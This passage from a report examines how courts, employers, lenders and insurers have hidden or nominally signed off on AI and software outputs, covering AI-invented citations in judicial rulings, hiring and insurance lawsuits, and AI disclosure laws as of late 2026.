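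Lichtman did not mention AI or ask Neals to reconsider, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day, with a note that it had been "entered in error". When the ABA Journal telephoned, an assistant said the court was "unable to comment".

Neals (2025) issued a new 60-page opinion on 19 August and again refused to dismiss the case. A footnote says the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" but does not mention AI. Grassley (2025) was therefore wrong to complain, in a letter to Neals, that the new opinion did not mention the withdrawn one.

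Neals (2025) explained in his reply to the senator's questions that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone. His chambers had banned this only by word of mouth, and he has since put the ban in writing. A written rule might not have stopped the intern, who was also breaking a strict policy at the law school.

The two judges' letters, dated a day apart, contain several nearly identical sentences. Both describe "several levels of review" and an early draft "that should have never been docketed". Both accounts may well be true, but the shared wording suggests that the judges used a common template or received the same advice, so it would be a mistake to count the letters as two independent explanations. Neither letter is a sworn statement.

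### What happened to the first versions

Both judges said they took the flawed versions out of public view because someone might cite them. The worry was reasonable, since lawyers in another securities case had already presented Neals's June opinion as supporting authority. After their opponents pointed out the errors, the lawyers said they would withdraw it.

A court can deal with that risk by leaving the old order on the docket and labelling it as superseded, as Mississippi's lawyers requested. Wingate replied that the docket entries show the order was replaced, and that no policy requires a judge to mark a corrected order as corrected. But someone who reads only the replacement sees a document dated 20 July and no sign that it was written after the state complained on 22 July.

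Removing the original ruling from the case file also removes evidence of AI use. A researcher who had only Wingate's corrected order would find one invented precedent. The original contained more than twenty false names and quotations, which are far harder to explain as a human mistake. The clerks' offices keep copies of both withdrawn rulings, but the rulings remained in the case files only because the opposing lawyers had attached them to their own filings. Smith wrote that his court was "lucky" that Mississippi's lawyers had done so.

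### Two cases in Quebec

In March 2026 La Presse reported on a Quebec Superior Court judgment of more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case. The defendants are appealing and allege that the judge cited Supreme Court of Canada decisions that do not exist. *Where's the source for this?*, in the legal magazine National, described the case before anyone had confirmed that AI was involved. Invented precedents suggest AI, but a judge can also copy one from a lawyer's brief, so this case is much weaker evidence than the two American ones, in which the judges admitted that AI was involved. Quebec's courts have since adopted joint guidelines on AI, CFJC Today reports.

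The same court has annulled a decision by a private arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, because he relied on AI. An association of care homes and one of its members were in dispute with a Montreal health authority. In August 2025 Jeanniot dismissed their claim without hearing its merits because they had missed a deadline in the contract. According to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, they went to court, arguing among other things that he had cited many authorities that did not exist.

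On 22 April 2026 Judge Martin Sheehan annulled the arbitrator's award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator (Law360, *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision*, 2026). The false references were central to the arbitrator's reasoning, according to BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026). *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) quotes the court's finding that the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power".

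Sookman (2026) traces this to an old principle that whoever decides a case must have heard it. Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's decision. According to Administrative Law Matters, the court accepted that clerks and colleagues may help draft reasons, so the objection is to handing over the judgment itself.

Sheehan's reasoning could therefore cover more cases than the Fifth Circuit's. Smith objected to falsehoods and bad law, and a flawless AI draft would have contained neither. On Sheehan's principle, a flawless draft could still be invalid if the arbitrator had let a program decide for him, though the losing side would have struggled to prove that he had without the invented references.

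### How courts treat lawyers

A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court vouches that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the filing, and judges can punish lawyers who break this rule. Grassley's letters list fines of $5,000 for a motion with eight invented citations and $2,000 for a lawyer in Massachusetts, and the removal of three lawyers from another case. A federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from a dispute in which both sides had filed briefs with AI errors, according to Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs*. In Quebec, a court sanctioned even a man without a lawyer after his opponents found eight faulty citations in his filings.

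Judges do not always punish AI errors in filings. Law360's *Miss. Judge Declines New Sanctions Over AI Citations* reports that another Mississippi judge decided that sanctions from one federal court were enough to cover separate AI errors in a second federal court. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) does not systematically track how judges respond to such errors, so nobody can say how typical any of these outcomes is.

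Wingate's removal from the Mississippi case resembles a lawyer's disqualification, although it came fifteen months after the order and included no fine. Any personal discipline seems to have fallen on junior staff. Both judges wrote that they had taken "appropriate action" over the clerk or intern, but did not say what it was. Bruce Green, a legal ethics professor at Fordham Law School, told Bloomberg Law that judges can also face sanctions for such errors, because ethics rules require them to be competent and diligent.

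Lawyers and judges are treated most differently in whether they must explain their errors. In September 2025, a magistrate judge in Wingate's district ordered a lawyer to explain under oath how nonexistent authorities had got into a brief. The lawyer's case was also assigned to Wingate, who had told Mississippi a month earlier that his own errors needed no further explanation.

There are good reasons to treat judges differently. They need to deliberate in private, and a judge who feared fines for mistakes might decide cases less independently. Litigants can usually correct a bad ruling by appealing, but appeals are expensive and slow, and they do little for parties who never learn that AI was involved. Telling the parties which program produced an invented quotation would reveal almost nothing about how the judge weighed the arguments.

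### Wording or outcome

None of these cases shows whether AI changed who won. Wingate's distinction between unconfirmed information and "core legal reasoning" does not help much, because some of the false information bore on the legal questions. To grant a temporary restraining order, a judge normally must find that the plaintiffs are likely to win and would otherwise suffer serious harm. Cancelled programmes at three colleges would be evidence of harm, and the invented quotations concerned what the law forbids.

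Both American judges reached the same result after correcting their rulings, which is some evidence that AI had affected only the wording. The evidence is stronger for Neals, who took four weeks and wrote a full new opinion, than for Wingate, who replaced his order within a day and left an invented precedent in the replacement. Even a careful second look by the same judge is a weak test, because he has already publicly committed to an answer. Review by a judge who had never seen the AI's draft would be a better test.

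The errors in the CorMedix opinion don't show whether ChatGPT influenced the decision. The misdescribed cases and invented quotations that the ABA Journal lists all favour the shareholders, who won. The intern may have asked ChatGPT to support a decision Neals had already made, or ChatGPT may have misstated the law and made the shareholders' case look stronger than it was. The pattern may also reflect who was checking, since the company's lawyer had little reason to look for mistakes that helped his client.

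The intern's prompts would help distinguish between these explanations. A request for cases in which judges had refused to dismiss would suggest that the decision had already been made, while an open question about the law would mean that ChatGPT could have influenced it. Neither judge's letter includes the prompts or the AI's output.

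## Hiring, credit and insurance cases in which people sign off on scores

Lawyers caught the AI errors in those court rulings because a judgment explains its reasoning at length and cites sources that anyone can look up. Job rejections, loan refusals and insurers' denial letters contain little reasoning and few sources. A company can run an application through software, have an employee approve the result, and send the same few standard sentences it would have sent if a person had done all the work.

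Outsiders therefore depend on lawsuits, regulators and leaks. Most of the evidence from these sources concerns unfair outcomes or inaccurate reasons for decisions, and there is little public evidence of concealment itself.

### What a recruiter sees

Applicant-screening software extracts data such as job titles, skills and dates from CVs and application forms. It compares these with the vacancy's requirements, or with the profiles of people the employer has hired, and gives each applicant a score. The recruiter then sees a list sorted by score. Some employers also set a cut-off, and the recruiter never sees applicants who score below it.

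A ranked list can have much the same effect without any cut-off. Suppose 400 people apply, and a recruiter reads from the top and stops after 30 applications because she has enough good candidates. The other 370 get a rejection in the employer's name, although nobody has read their applications. The recruiter may honestly say that she made every decision herself, and most of the British employers who spoke to the ICO believed this of their own staff.

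Laws such as New York City's Local Law 144 give some applicants the right to know about automated scoring tools. Without that right, a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether a person read the application.

### Mobley v. Workday

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. He alleges that its AI recommendation system discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Four more plaintiffs, all over forty, have joined him. They say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were almost always rejected without an interview, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*.

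The plaintiffs are suing over disparate impact, which means that a practice harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. They do not need to prove that anybody hid the software. They knew they were applying through Workday, but applicants cannot tell from a company's name on an application page whether its software scored them or whether a recruiter paid attention to the score.

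Mobley argues that Workday acted as the employers' "agent", not as his employer. In July 2024 the court let the case go ahead, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains. If his argument succeeds, a software supplier could be liable for rejections that its customers sent under their own names.

On 16 May 2025 Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for a collective action on the age claim, which lets other applicants join the suit. People who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were at least 40 at the time had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*. Lin thought their situations were similar enough for a collective action because the plaintiffs had alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen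 applicants", in the words of Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*.

Workday replied, correctly, that the ruling "relies on allegations, not evidence", as quoted by People of Color in Tech (2026). Lin did not find that the software discriminates or that it caused anyone's rejection. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that Workday can still argue, once the two sides have exchanged evidence, that the applicants' situations differ too much for a joint case. Whether they do may depend on how employers handled sign-off. If some recruiters read every application and others never looked below a cut-off, the same recommendation would have had very different effects.

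In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, a position that two appeals courts have taken, according to HR Dive. Judge Lin's order of 6 March let most of the case proceed. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, describes the order's effect as "not much, carry on". Mobley has also asked to represent a wider class of applicants, and Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reported early in 2026 that the court had not yet ruled on that request.

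### The Eightfold lawsuit

The suit against Eightfold AI, which sells candidate rankings to large employers, deals more directly with concealment. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed it in a California state court on 20 January 2026. According to Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect*, the suit concerns process and transparency, while the Workday case concerns discriminatory outcomes.

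The plaintiffs suing Eightfold allege that it gathers data about applicants from social media profiles and other online sources. Its customers include Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). Eightfold allegedly gives each applicant a "likelihood of success" score from 0 to 5, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). It also allegedly attaches labels such as "team player" or "introvert". The suit says the platform filters out low-ranked candidates before any human reads their applications. Eightfold denies the allegations, Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law* reports.

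The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* relies mainly on a federal law about background reports. Companies that compile these reports must meet disclosure rules, and the people they report on can dispute mistakes. The plaintiffs, Kistler and Bhaumik, argue that an applicant's score and profile amount to such a report. If they are right, an applicant whose profile contains a wrong job history would have a chance to correct it.

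No court has yet ruled on the facts. The case had moved to federal court by late April 2026, when Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) listed it under a federal case number. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) described the plaintiffs' theory as still being tested in the case. Even a complete win for the plaintiffs would mainly establish what Eightfold owed to applicants, and would not show how much any recruiter at Microsoft or Chevron relied on the scores.

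### Turning a credit score into reasons

A scoring model produces only a number, so a lender that must give reasons for a refusal needs a second procedure to derive them from the number.

In a simple scorecard, each factor earns points, and the lender refuses applicants whose total falls below a pass mark. To pick the reasons, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with a benchmark and reports the largest shortfalls. The CFPB's commentary on refusal notices accepts at least two benchmarks: the average for applicants who only just passed and the average for all applicants. The choice can change the letter, as in this invented case with a pass mark of 100:

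| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment history | 38 | 40 | 2 | 45 | 7 |
| Income | 25 | 35 | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Time in current job | 22 | 25 | 3 | 35 | 13 |
| Total | 85 | 100 | 15 | 110 | 25 |

The main reason for refusing an applicant can depend on the comparison group. In this case it is income when the applicant is compared with people who just passed, and time in the current job when the comparison is with everybody. A refusal letter giving either reason would be accurate and would not have to mention a model.

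A machine-learning model is harder to explain than a scorecard that gives each input fixed points, because the effect of one input can depend on many others. Lenders often use a separate program to estimate how much each input raised or lowered the score, then match the inputs that lowered it most to stock phrases. The estimate may not reflect how the model reached the score, and the phrase may be much vaguer than the input. For example, if a model lowers an applicant's score for frequent small cash withdrawals, "unsatisfactory account history" is true but doesn't tell the applicant what to change.

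The CFPB tried to limit such generic reasons in 2023. It told lenders using AI or complex models that in many circumstances they could not simply rely on the checklist in its sample forms, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). A misleading reason is worse than a generic one because it can lead an applicant to try to fix the wrong problem, as it did Ms Hale.

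### What regulators found at lenders

CFPB examiners looked at how auto lenders chose their reasons. Some of the lenders' models used more than a thousand variables. CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reports that the lenders had not checked whether their procedures for selecting reasons gave accurate results. The examiners told them to test those procedures, and the lenders reported on their efforts.

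This finding is credible because examiners can see a lender's internal systems. But it concerns missing checks, and the CFPB did not say that any particular letter was false. The agency also withholds lenders' names and generally uses the plural "institutions" to protect their anonymity, so the practice may have come from a single company.

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a settlement. The state Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations. Earnest denies them, and no court has ruled on them.

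When Earnest's employees refused an application by hand, they had to choose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Its models took account of an applicant's education, including the school's rank, the type of degree and the average loan default rate of the school's former students. Some versions of the menu did not include all of these factors. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another one. An applicant whose school had lowered her score could therefore receive a letter that gave a different reason for the refusal.

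Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. This model sometimes failed to produce a specific reason, and an employee then had to work out why the scoring model had refused the applicant, "without insight as to why the model declined the application". The employee could do little more than guess, and the letter would give that guess as the lender's reason.

On the state's account, this is concealed AI involvement by the definition used here, since software influenced the refusals and the letters misstated how. The attorney general did not accuse Earnest of hiding its models, though, and Earnest had mentioned its underwriting technology in its advertising. The menu may just have been badly maintained software. Under the settlement, Earnest must keep data on the model's inputs and prediction for each application and on how the company used the prediction. It must also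 have a way to check every reason on every notice.

### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reporters had seen internal spreadsheets that counted each doctor's cases, and former Cigna doctors told them these were denials. The spreadsheets listed 121,000 for one medical director, Cheryl Dopke.

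Cigna's system is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna listed the diagnoses for which it would pay for each test or treatment, and software compares the codes on a doctor's bill with that list. If they do not match, the claim goes to one of Cigna's medical directors to be refused. Former employees said these doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening a patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. Alan Muney, whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed the cases.

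The patient then received a letter signed by a doctor. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, got one signed by Dopke, in which Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test because it was not "medically necessary". The test had found a deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer disagreed seven months after the test, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

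Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a fuller reply, Cigna said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that medical directors review claims whose codes don't match. The criticism is about how the doctors treated the other 6%, so the payment rate is not evidence against it.

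Cigna also said that PxDx only matches codes and involves no algorithms, AI or machine learning. A list of permitted pairs is much simpler than a language model, and many people would not call it AI. PxDx is still relevant here because it is the best-documented case in hiring, credit or insurance of people allegedly signing off in name only, and a doctor who approves refusals in bulk does not examine them more closely because the software is simple.

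### The Cigna lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, accusing it of breaking its promise that medical directors would decide whether care was necessary. Judge Dale Drozd's March 2025 ruling shows how hard it is to sue over a review process that patients cannot see. Julie Kessel, a Cigna medical officer, said in a sworn statement that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter and that the company had no such letters for three of the six plaintiffs. The three replied that Cigna routinely failed to disclose PxDx, but they had no evidence of this. Drozd therefore removed them from the claims about PxDx (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025).

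They may have been wrong about their own cases. Suzanne Kisting-Leung's claim was for an ultrasound, and Cigna says that PxDx is not used for most ultrasounds. But if Cigna had sent some PxDx denials without the separate letter, its files would have contained the evidence.

The evidence on disclosure conflicts even for a plaintiff who stayed in the case. Randall Rentsch says he learned of PxDx only from ProPublica's article, but his own complaint describes a letter from Cigna indicating that PxDx had reviewed his claims. Drozd remarked on this tension. Cigna denies sending him the letter.

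Drozd dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits because none had identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. He let three plaintiffs continue with a claim that Cigna breached its duties as the plans' administrator, and two of them could also pursue a claim under California's unfair competition law. On the facts they alleged, he thought that a medical director who just "pushes the button" would not satisfy the plan's wording, according to Courthouse News, which quotes him. A judge assumes at that stage that the allegations are true, so Drozd made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did.

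In its formal response to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted that it used PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary and that it had refused some services for two of the remaining plaintiffs after a PxDx review. The *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) sets out what the two sides still dispute. The patients call the doctors' part "superficial rubber-stamping". Cigna says that its doctors could see the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial, and that the figure of 1.2 seconds is inaccurate. Records of how long each doctor spent on reviews would help considerably to settle this dispute.

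By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses under oath. The remaining plaintiffs, Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh, proposed to file their request for a class action by 29 October, with Cigna's reply due in January 2027, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). A similar case, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, is under way in Connecticut. Neither case has produced a finding on whether the doctors reviewed the claims.

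### Why the evidence is weaker than in policing and courts

The hiring evidence is the weakest of the three because it consists largely of allegations by rejected applicants who did not see the recruiter's screen. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law had not brought a case of its own over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), although it supported Mobley with a brief. The credit evidence is more reliable because regulators have examined lenders directly, but it is mostly about whether the stated reasons were accurate. The Cigna spreadsheets are the only evidence here with figures on sign-off. They cover one insurer over two months, and Cigna disputes the reporters' interpretation of them.

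Outsiders can check more of what police and judges do than of what private employers and insurers do. Reporters could use public records laws to get search logs from police departments, but those laws generally do not cover private employers or insurers. A criminal defendant has a lawyer and some right to see the prosecution's evidence, while a rejected applicant has to sue to get evidence and needs some reason to suspect the software before suing. Small sums also discourage lawsuits, since few people would hire a lawyer over a $350 blood test.

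Nobody has published a comparison of an employer's or lender's scoring logs with the letters it sent, like the one reporters made from Miami's log of face searches. The weaker evidence therefore does not mean that companies conceal AI less often than the police do.

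## Disclosure laws and what compliance checks have found

Mobley and the Cigna patients had to sue to get evidence of how software had handled their cases. Disclosure laws could spare people that expense, and legislators have passed several since 2021. Each law has a trigger, the condition under which an organisation must disclose its use of AI. Many triggers depend on how heavily someone relied on the AI, and the organisation usually judges that itself.

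The main rules stood as follows on 5 December 2026:

| Rule | What triggers it | Who learns what | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 524 | AI drafts any part of a police report from camera recordings or dictation | Readers of the report: that AI helped to write it, and which program | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Utah SB 180 | Generative AI creates any part of a police record | Readers of the record: that it contains AI content | In force since 7 May 2025 |
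| Maryland § 2-504 | Police run a face search in a relevant investigation | The defendant: systems, databases and the results police followed up | In force since 1 October 2024 |
| California court rule 10.430 | A work for the public consists entirely of AI output | The public: that the court used AI | In force since 1 September 2025 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | A tool "substantially assists or replaces" a hiring or promotion decision | Candidates: that the employer uses the tool. The public: a summary of a bias audit | City has enforced it since July 2023 |
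| Illinois HB 3773 | An employer uses AI in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal | Employees: that the employer uses AI | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 947 | An employer "primarily relied" on a system to discipline or dismiss | The employee: that it did so | From 1 July 2027 |
| California privacy rules | A system "substantially replaces" human decision-making | Consumers: how the system works, before it processes their data | From 1 January 2027 |
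| Colorado SB 26-189 | AI output "materially influences" a consequential decision | Consumers: a general notice beforehand, and the system's role after a bad outcome | From 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it |
| US credit rules | A lender refuses credit | The applicant: the main reasons, with no need to mention AI | In force |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A significant decision rests solely on automated processing | The person affected: the logic involved | In force since 2018 |
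| EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 86 | A high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about someone | The person affected: that the organisation uses the system, and an explanation on request | From 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and policing; from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

### Police reports and face searches

California has the most detailed law on AI-written police reports. *Penal Code section 13663* (SB 524) requires every police agency to have a policy that makes officers who use AI to write a report name the program and add a fixed sentence saying that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must also sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail showing who used the program and which recordings the draft was based on.

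A defence lawyer who gets the draft can compare it with the signed report and see what changed, but may not learn who changed it. The first version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025) would have required the audit trail to identify anyone who edited the report, but lawmakers dropped that requirement.

The state's public defenders sponsored the bill, and police chiefs and an officers' association opposed it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025). Senator Jesse Arreguín, who wrote the bill, argued that existing products could already add the footer and keep the audit trail. The digital rights group EFF replied in effect that one of these products, Axon's Draft One, could not comply without a redesign because it did not keep first drafts.

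SB 524 defines AI as programs that draft reports from camera recordings or improve an officer's dictated report. An officer who types a few notes into a general chatbot and asks for a narrative may therefore not have to disclose it. The immigration agent in Chicago used ChatGPT in roughly this way. California could not have bound a federal agent, but a city officer in California could do the same.

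The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies to any police record that generative AI helped to create. The record must include a disclaimer that AI was used and the author's certification that they checked it for accuracy. Readers therefore know that AI was involved, but they cannot tell which sentences it wrote, because Utah does not require agencies to keep drafts.

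A second Utah bill would have made police publish their AI programs' safeguard settings and state whether officers could switch them off. Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) lists one setting that requires a minimum amount of human editing and another that inserts obvious errors into a draft, presumably to test whether the officer reads it. The Senate passed the bill 28–0, but FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) does not show the House passing it before the Senate filed it on 6 March.

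Maryland's *Criminal Procedure § 2-504* requires the state to tell a defendant whether police used face recognition, which systems and databases they searched, and what results "led to further investigative action". Prosecutors must do this even if the defence does not ask, according to EDRM's *Facial Recognition Technology in Maryland Criminal Cases* (2026). But that last requirement leaves out candidates whom detectives ignored, and New Jersey's public defender argued in the Miles case that the other names on the search's candidate list may be what the defence most needs.

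The Security Industry Association's *Nation's Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) counts Maryland as the thirteenth state to restrict police face recognition or set conditions on it. Not all of these states' laws require disclosure to defendants. Since 2022, Colorado has required police to disclose their use of face recognition, and the Miles ruling now requires New Jersey prosecutors to disclose it.

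A duty to disclose does little good if the police have kept no records of what they did. In February 2023 a man robbed a phone shop in Rockville, Maryland, of about $200. Police ran a still from the shop's camera through a face recognition program and got the name Craig Johnson. Prosecutors knew about the search that month but told Johnson's lawyer only eight days before his trial a year later. They produced one three-page email and could not say which program the police had used. The judge offered to postpone the trial, but Johnson, who had already spent a year in jail, declined. A jury convicted him.

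Maryland's appeals court reversed in August 2025. The victim had not identified Johnson before the trial, so the investigation of him had started with the search. Nazarian (2025), in *Craig Donnell Johnson v. State of Maryland*, wrote that a postponement would have been pointless because the state had no more information to give. He added that it would set "a terrible precedent" to let the state use face recognition to identify a man, lose the basis for the identification and still rely on the results. The ruling applies Maryland's general rule on disclosing identifications because the case went to trial before the new statute took effect. The opinion is unreported and does not bind other courts.

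### Courts' rules for themselves

Courts have placed much lighter duties on judges. The US federal courts issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, eleven days after Judge Wingate's flawed order in Mississippi. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the guidance warns judges and staff not to delegate decisions to AI and recommends that they "consider whether" to disclose its use. Judges can therefore follow the guidance without disclosing AI use, as long as they have considered doing so.

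Under California's binding rule 10.430, a court that allows generative AI must have a policy requiring disclosure when the final version of a work for the public consists entirely of AI output. One sentence written by a clerk would be enough to avoid this requirement. The rule also excludes judges' work on deciding cases, which is covered by a separate standard that says only that judges should consider disclosure. Quebec's courts also chose guidelines when they addressed AI in 2026.

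### Hiring and dismissal

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use an automated hiring tool to commission an independent bias audit of it each year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" a person's judgment. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight and the interview 45% is therefore not covered, although the score may well decide who gets the job.

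Illinois HB 3773 requires employers to give notice when they use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, however small the AI's part. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep the data from automated decision systems for four years but do not require them to tell applicants about the systems. Those records could help an applicant who sues.

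Federal agencies have withdrawn some of their guidance on AI in hiring. In 2024 the CFPB advised that the law on background reports could cover algorithmic scores of workers, and the plaintiffs in the Eightfold lawsuit make much the same argument. The CFPB withdrew this advice in May 2025. The law did not change, so the plaintiffs can still make their argument, but they can no longer cite the advice as the agency's current view.

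California's new privacy rules can apply even when a person nominally signs off on a decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes in *A view from DC* that a system "substantially replaces" human decision-making when a business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. The recruiter in the ICO's example who only glances at low-scoring candidates would fail that test. Small companies are exempt unless they handle the data of at least 100,000 people or households or make most of their money from selling or sharing personal data.

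### Credit and European law

US lenders must give reasons for refusing credit whether or not they used software, so the duty does not depend on how much the software contributed to the decision. But the reasons need not mention the software, as Ms Hale's case showed.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. Under a strict reading of "solely", a lender could avoid these duties by having someone click a button to approve the result. The Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21), which treats the credit agency's score as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

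The court went further in February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check rated her credit as too weak. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her only a formula would not. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it would have to show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

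These rulings help people who already know about the score. The EU's AI Act would help people find out about it. Under Article 26(11), an organisation must inform people when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist in making decisions about them, and Article 26(7) requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using one at work. Article 86 lets a person who is significantly and adversely affected by a decision ask what role the system played. Assisting a decision is a low threshold, but under Article 6(3) a supplier may conclude that its product is not high-risk because it does not materially influence decisions. A supplier cannot use this exemption if its product profiles people, as most hiring and credit scores do.

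An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Hiring and credit systems now have until December 2027 to comply. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so it gives rejected applicants little help until then.

### Who decides whether the duty applies

Whether AI "substantially assisted" or "materially influenced" a decision depends on how much the decision-maker relied on it, which is seldom clear from a single case. A manager who has seen a score also has a motive to conclude that it made little difference, because then she doesn't have to send a notice.

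Under a law with a reliance threshold, the British employers who misunderstood their own recruitment software would have concluded, wrongly but in good faith, that they had nothing to disclose.

Legislators still have reasons for setting thresholds. A law that covered every use of software would apply to spelling checkers, and people who got an AI notice with every letter would soon stop reading them. Colorado excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses. Thresholds also limit costs. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the state's retreat from its broader 2024 law to mounting concern about overregulation. A threshold can also encourage proper human review by exempting decisions that receive it, but an employer can get the same exemption by merely claiming that the review took place.

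California's SB 947, a bill on discipline and dismissal, was narrowed to require notice in fewer cases as it went through the legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill in 2025, calling part of it overly burdensome. SB 947 at first required notice after a decision if a system had made it or substantially assisted in it, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026). California Legislature's *SB 947* analyses a version that required a person to carry out an independent investigation if the output was used at all "to assist" in a decision. By June, the bill required notice only if the employer had "primarily relied" on the system.

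Newsom signed the bill on 30 September. The employers' group CalChamber had complained of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", as quoted in WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The complaint about undefined standards has some merit, since the final text does not define "primarily".

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), also no longer requires an independent investigation. A person must corroborate the decision but may use the same data that produced the system's output. If a faulty scanner led a warehouse system to flag a worker as slow, her manager could check the flag against the scanner data, find that they match, and dismiss her. He would have complied without discovering the fault.

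California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, which carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation. In a case over the ban on relying solely on an automated system, or over the lack of a human check, they need only show that the employer used such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. The employer must then prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules, which is sensible because the employer has the evidence. But officials must first find out that the employer used a system. A worker could tell them, but she is notified only if the employer accepts that it primarily relied on one.

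### Colorado's proposed presumption

Colorado's Department of Law has proposed to rely less on the employer's own judgment. Under its draft rules of 6 October 2026, a system would be presumed to have materially influenced a decision if its output was about the person concerned, the decision-maker reviewed that output and the outcome was consistent with it. The organisation could rebut the presumption with evidence from the time of the decision, such as proof that someone had independently reviewed substantial information.

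Mr Ortiz's refusal of Ms Hale would meet all three conditions, because the amber flag suggested declining her, he saw the flag, and he declined her. The bank could hardly rebut the presumption with a file that records only "Reviewed by R. Ortiz".

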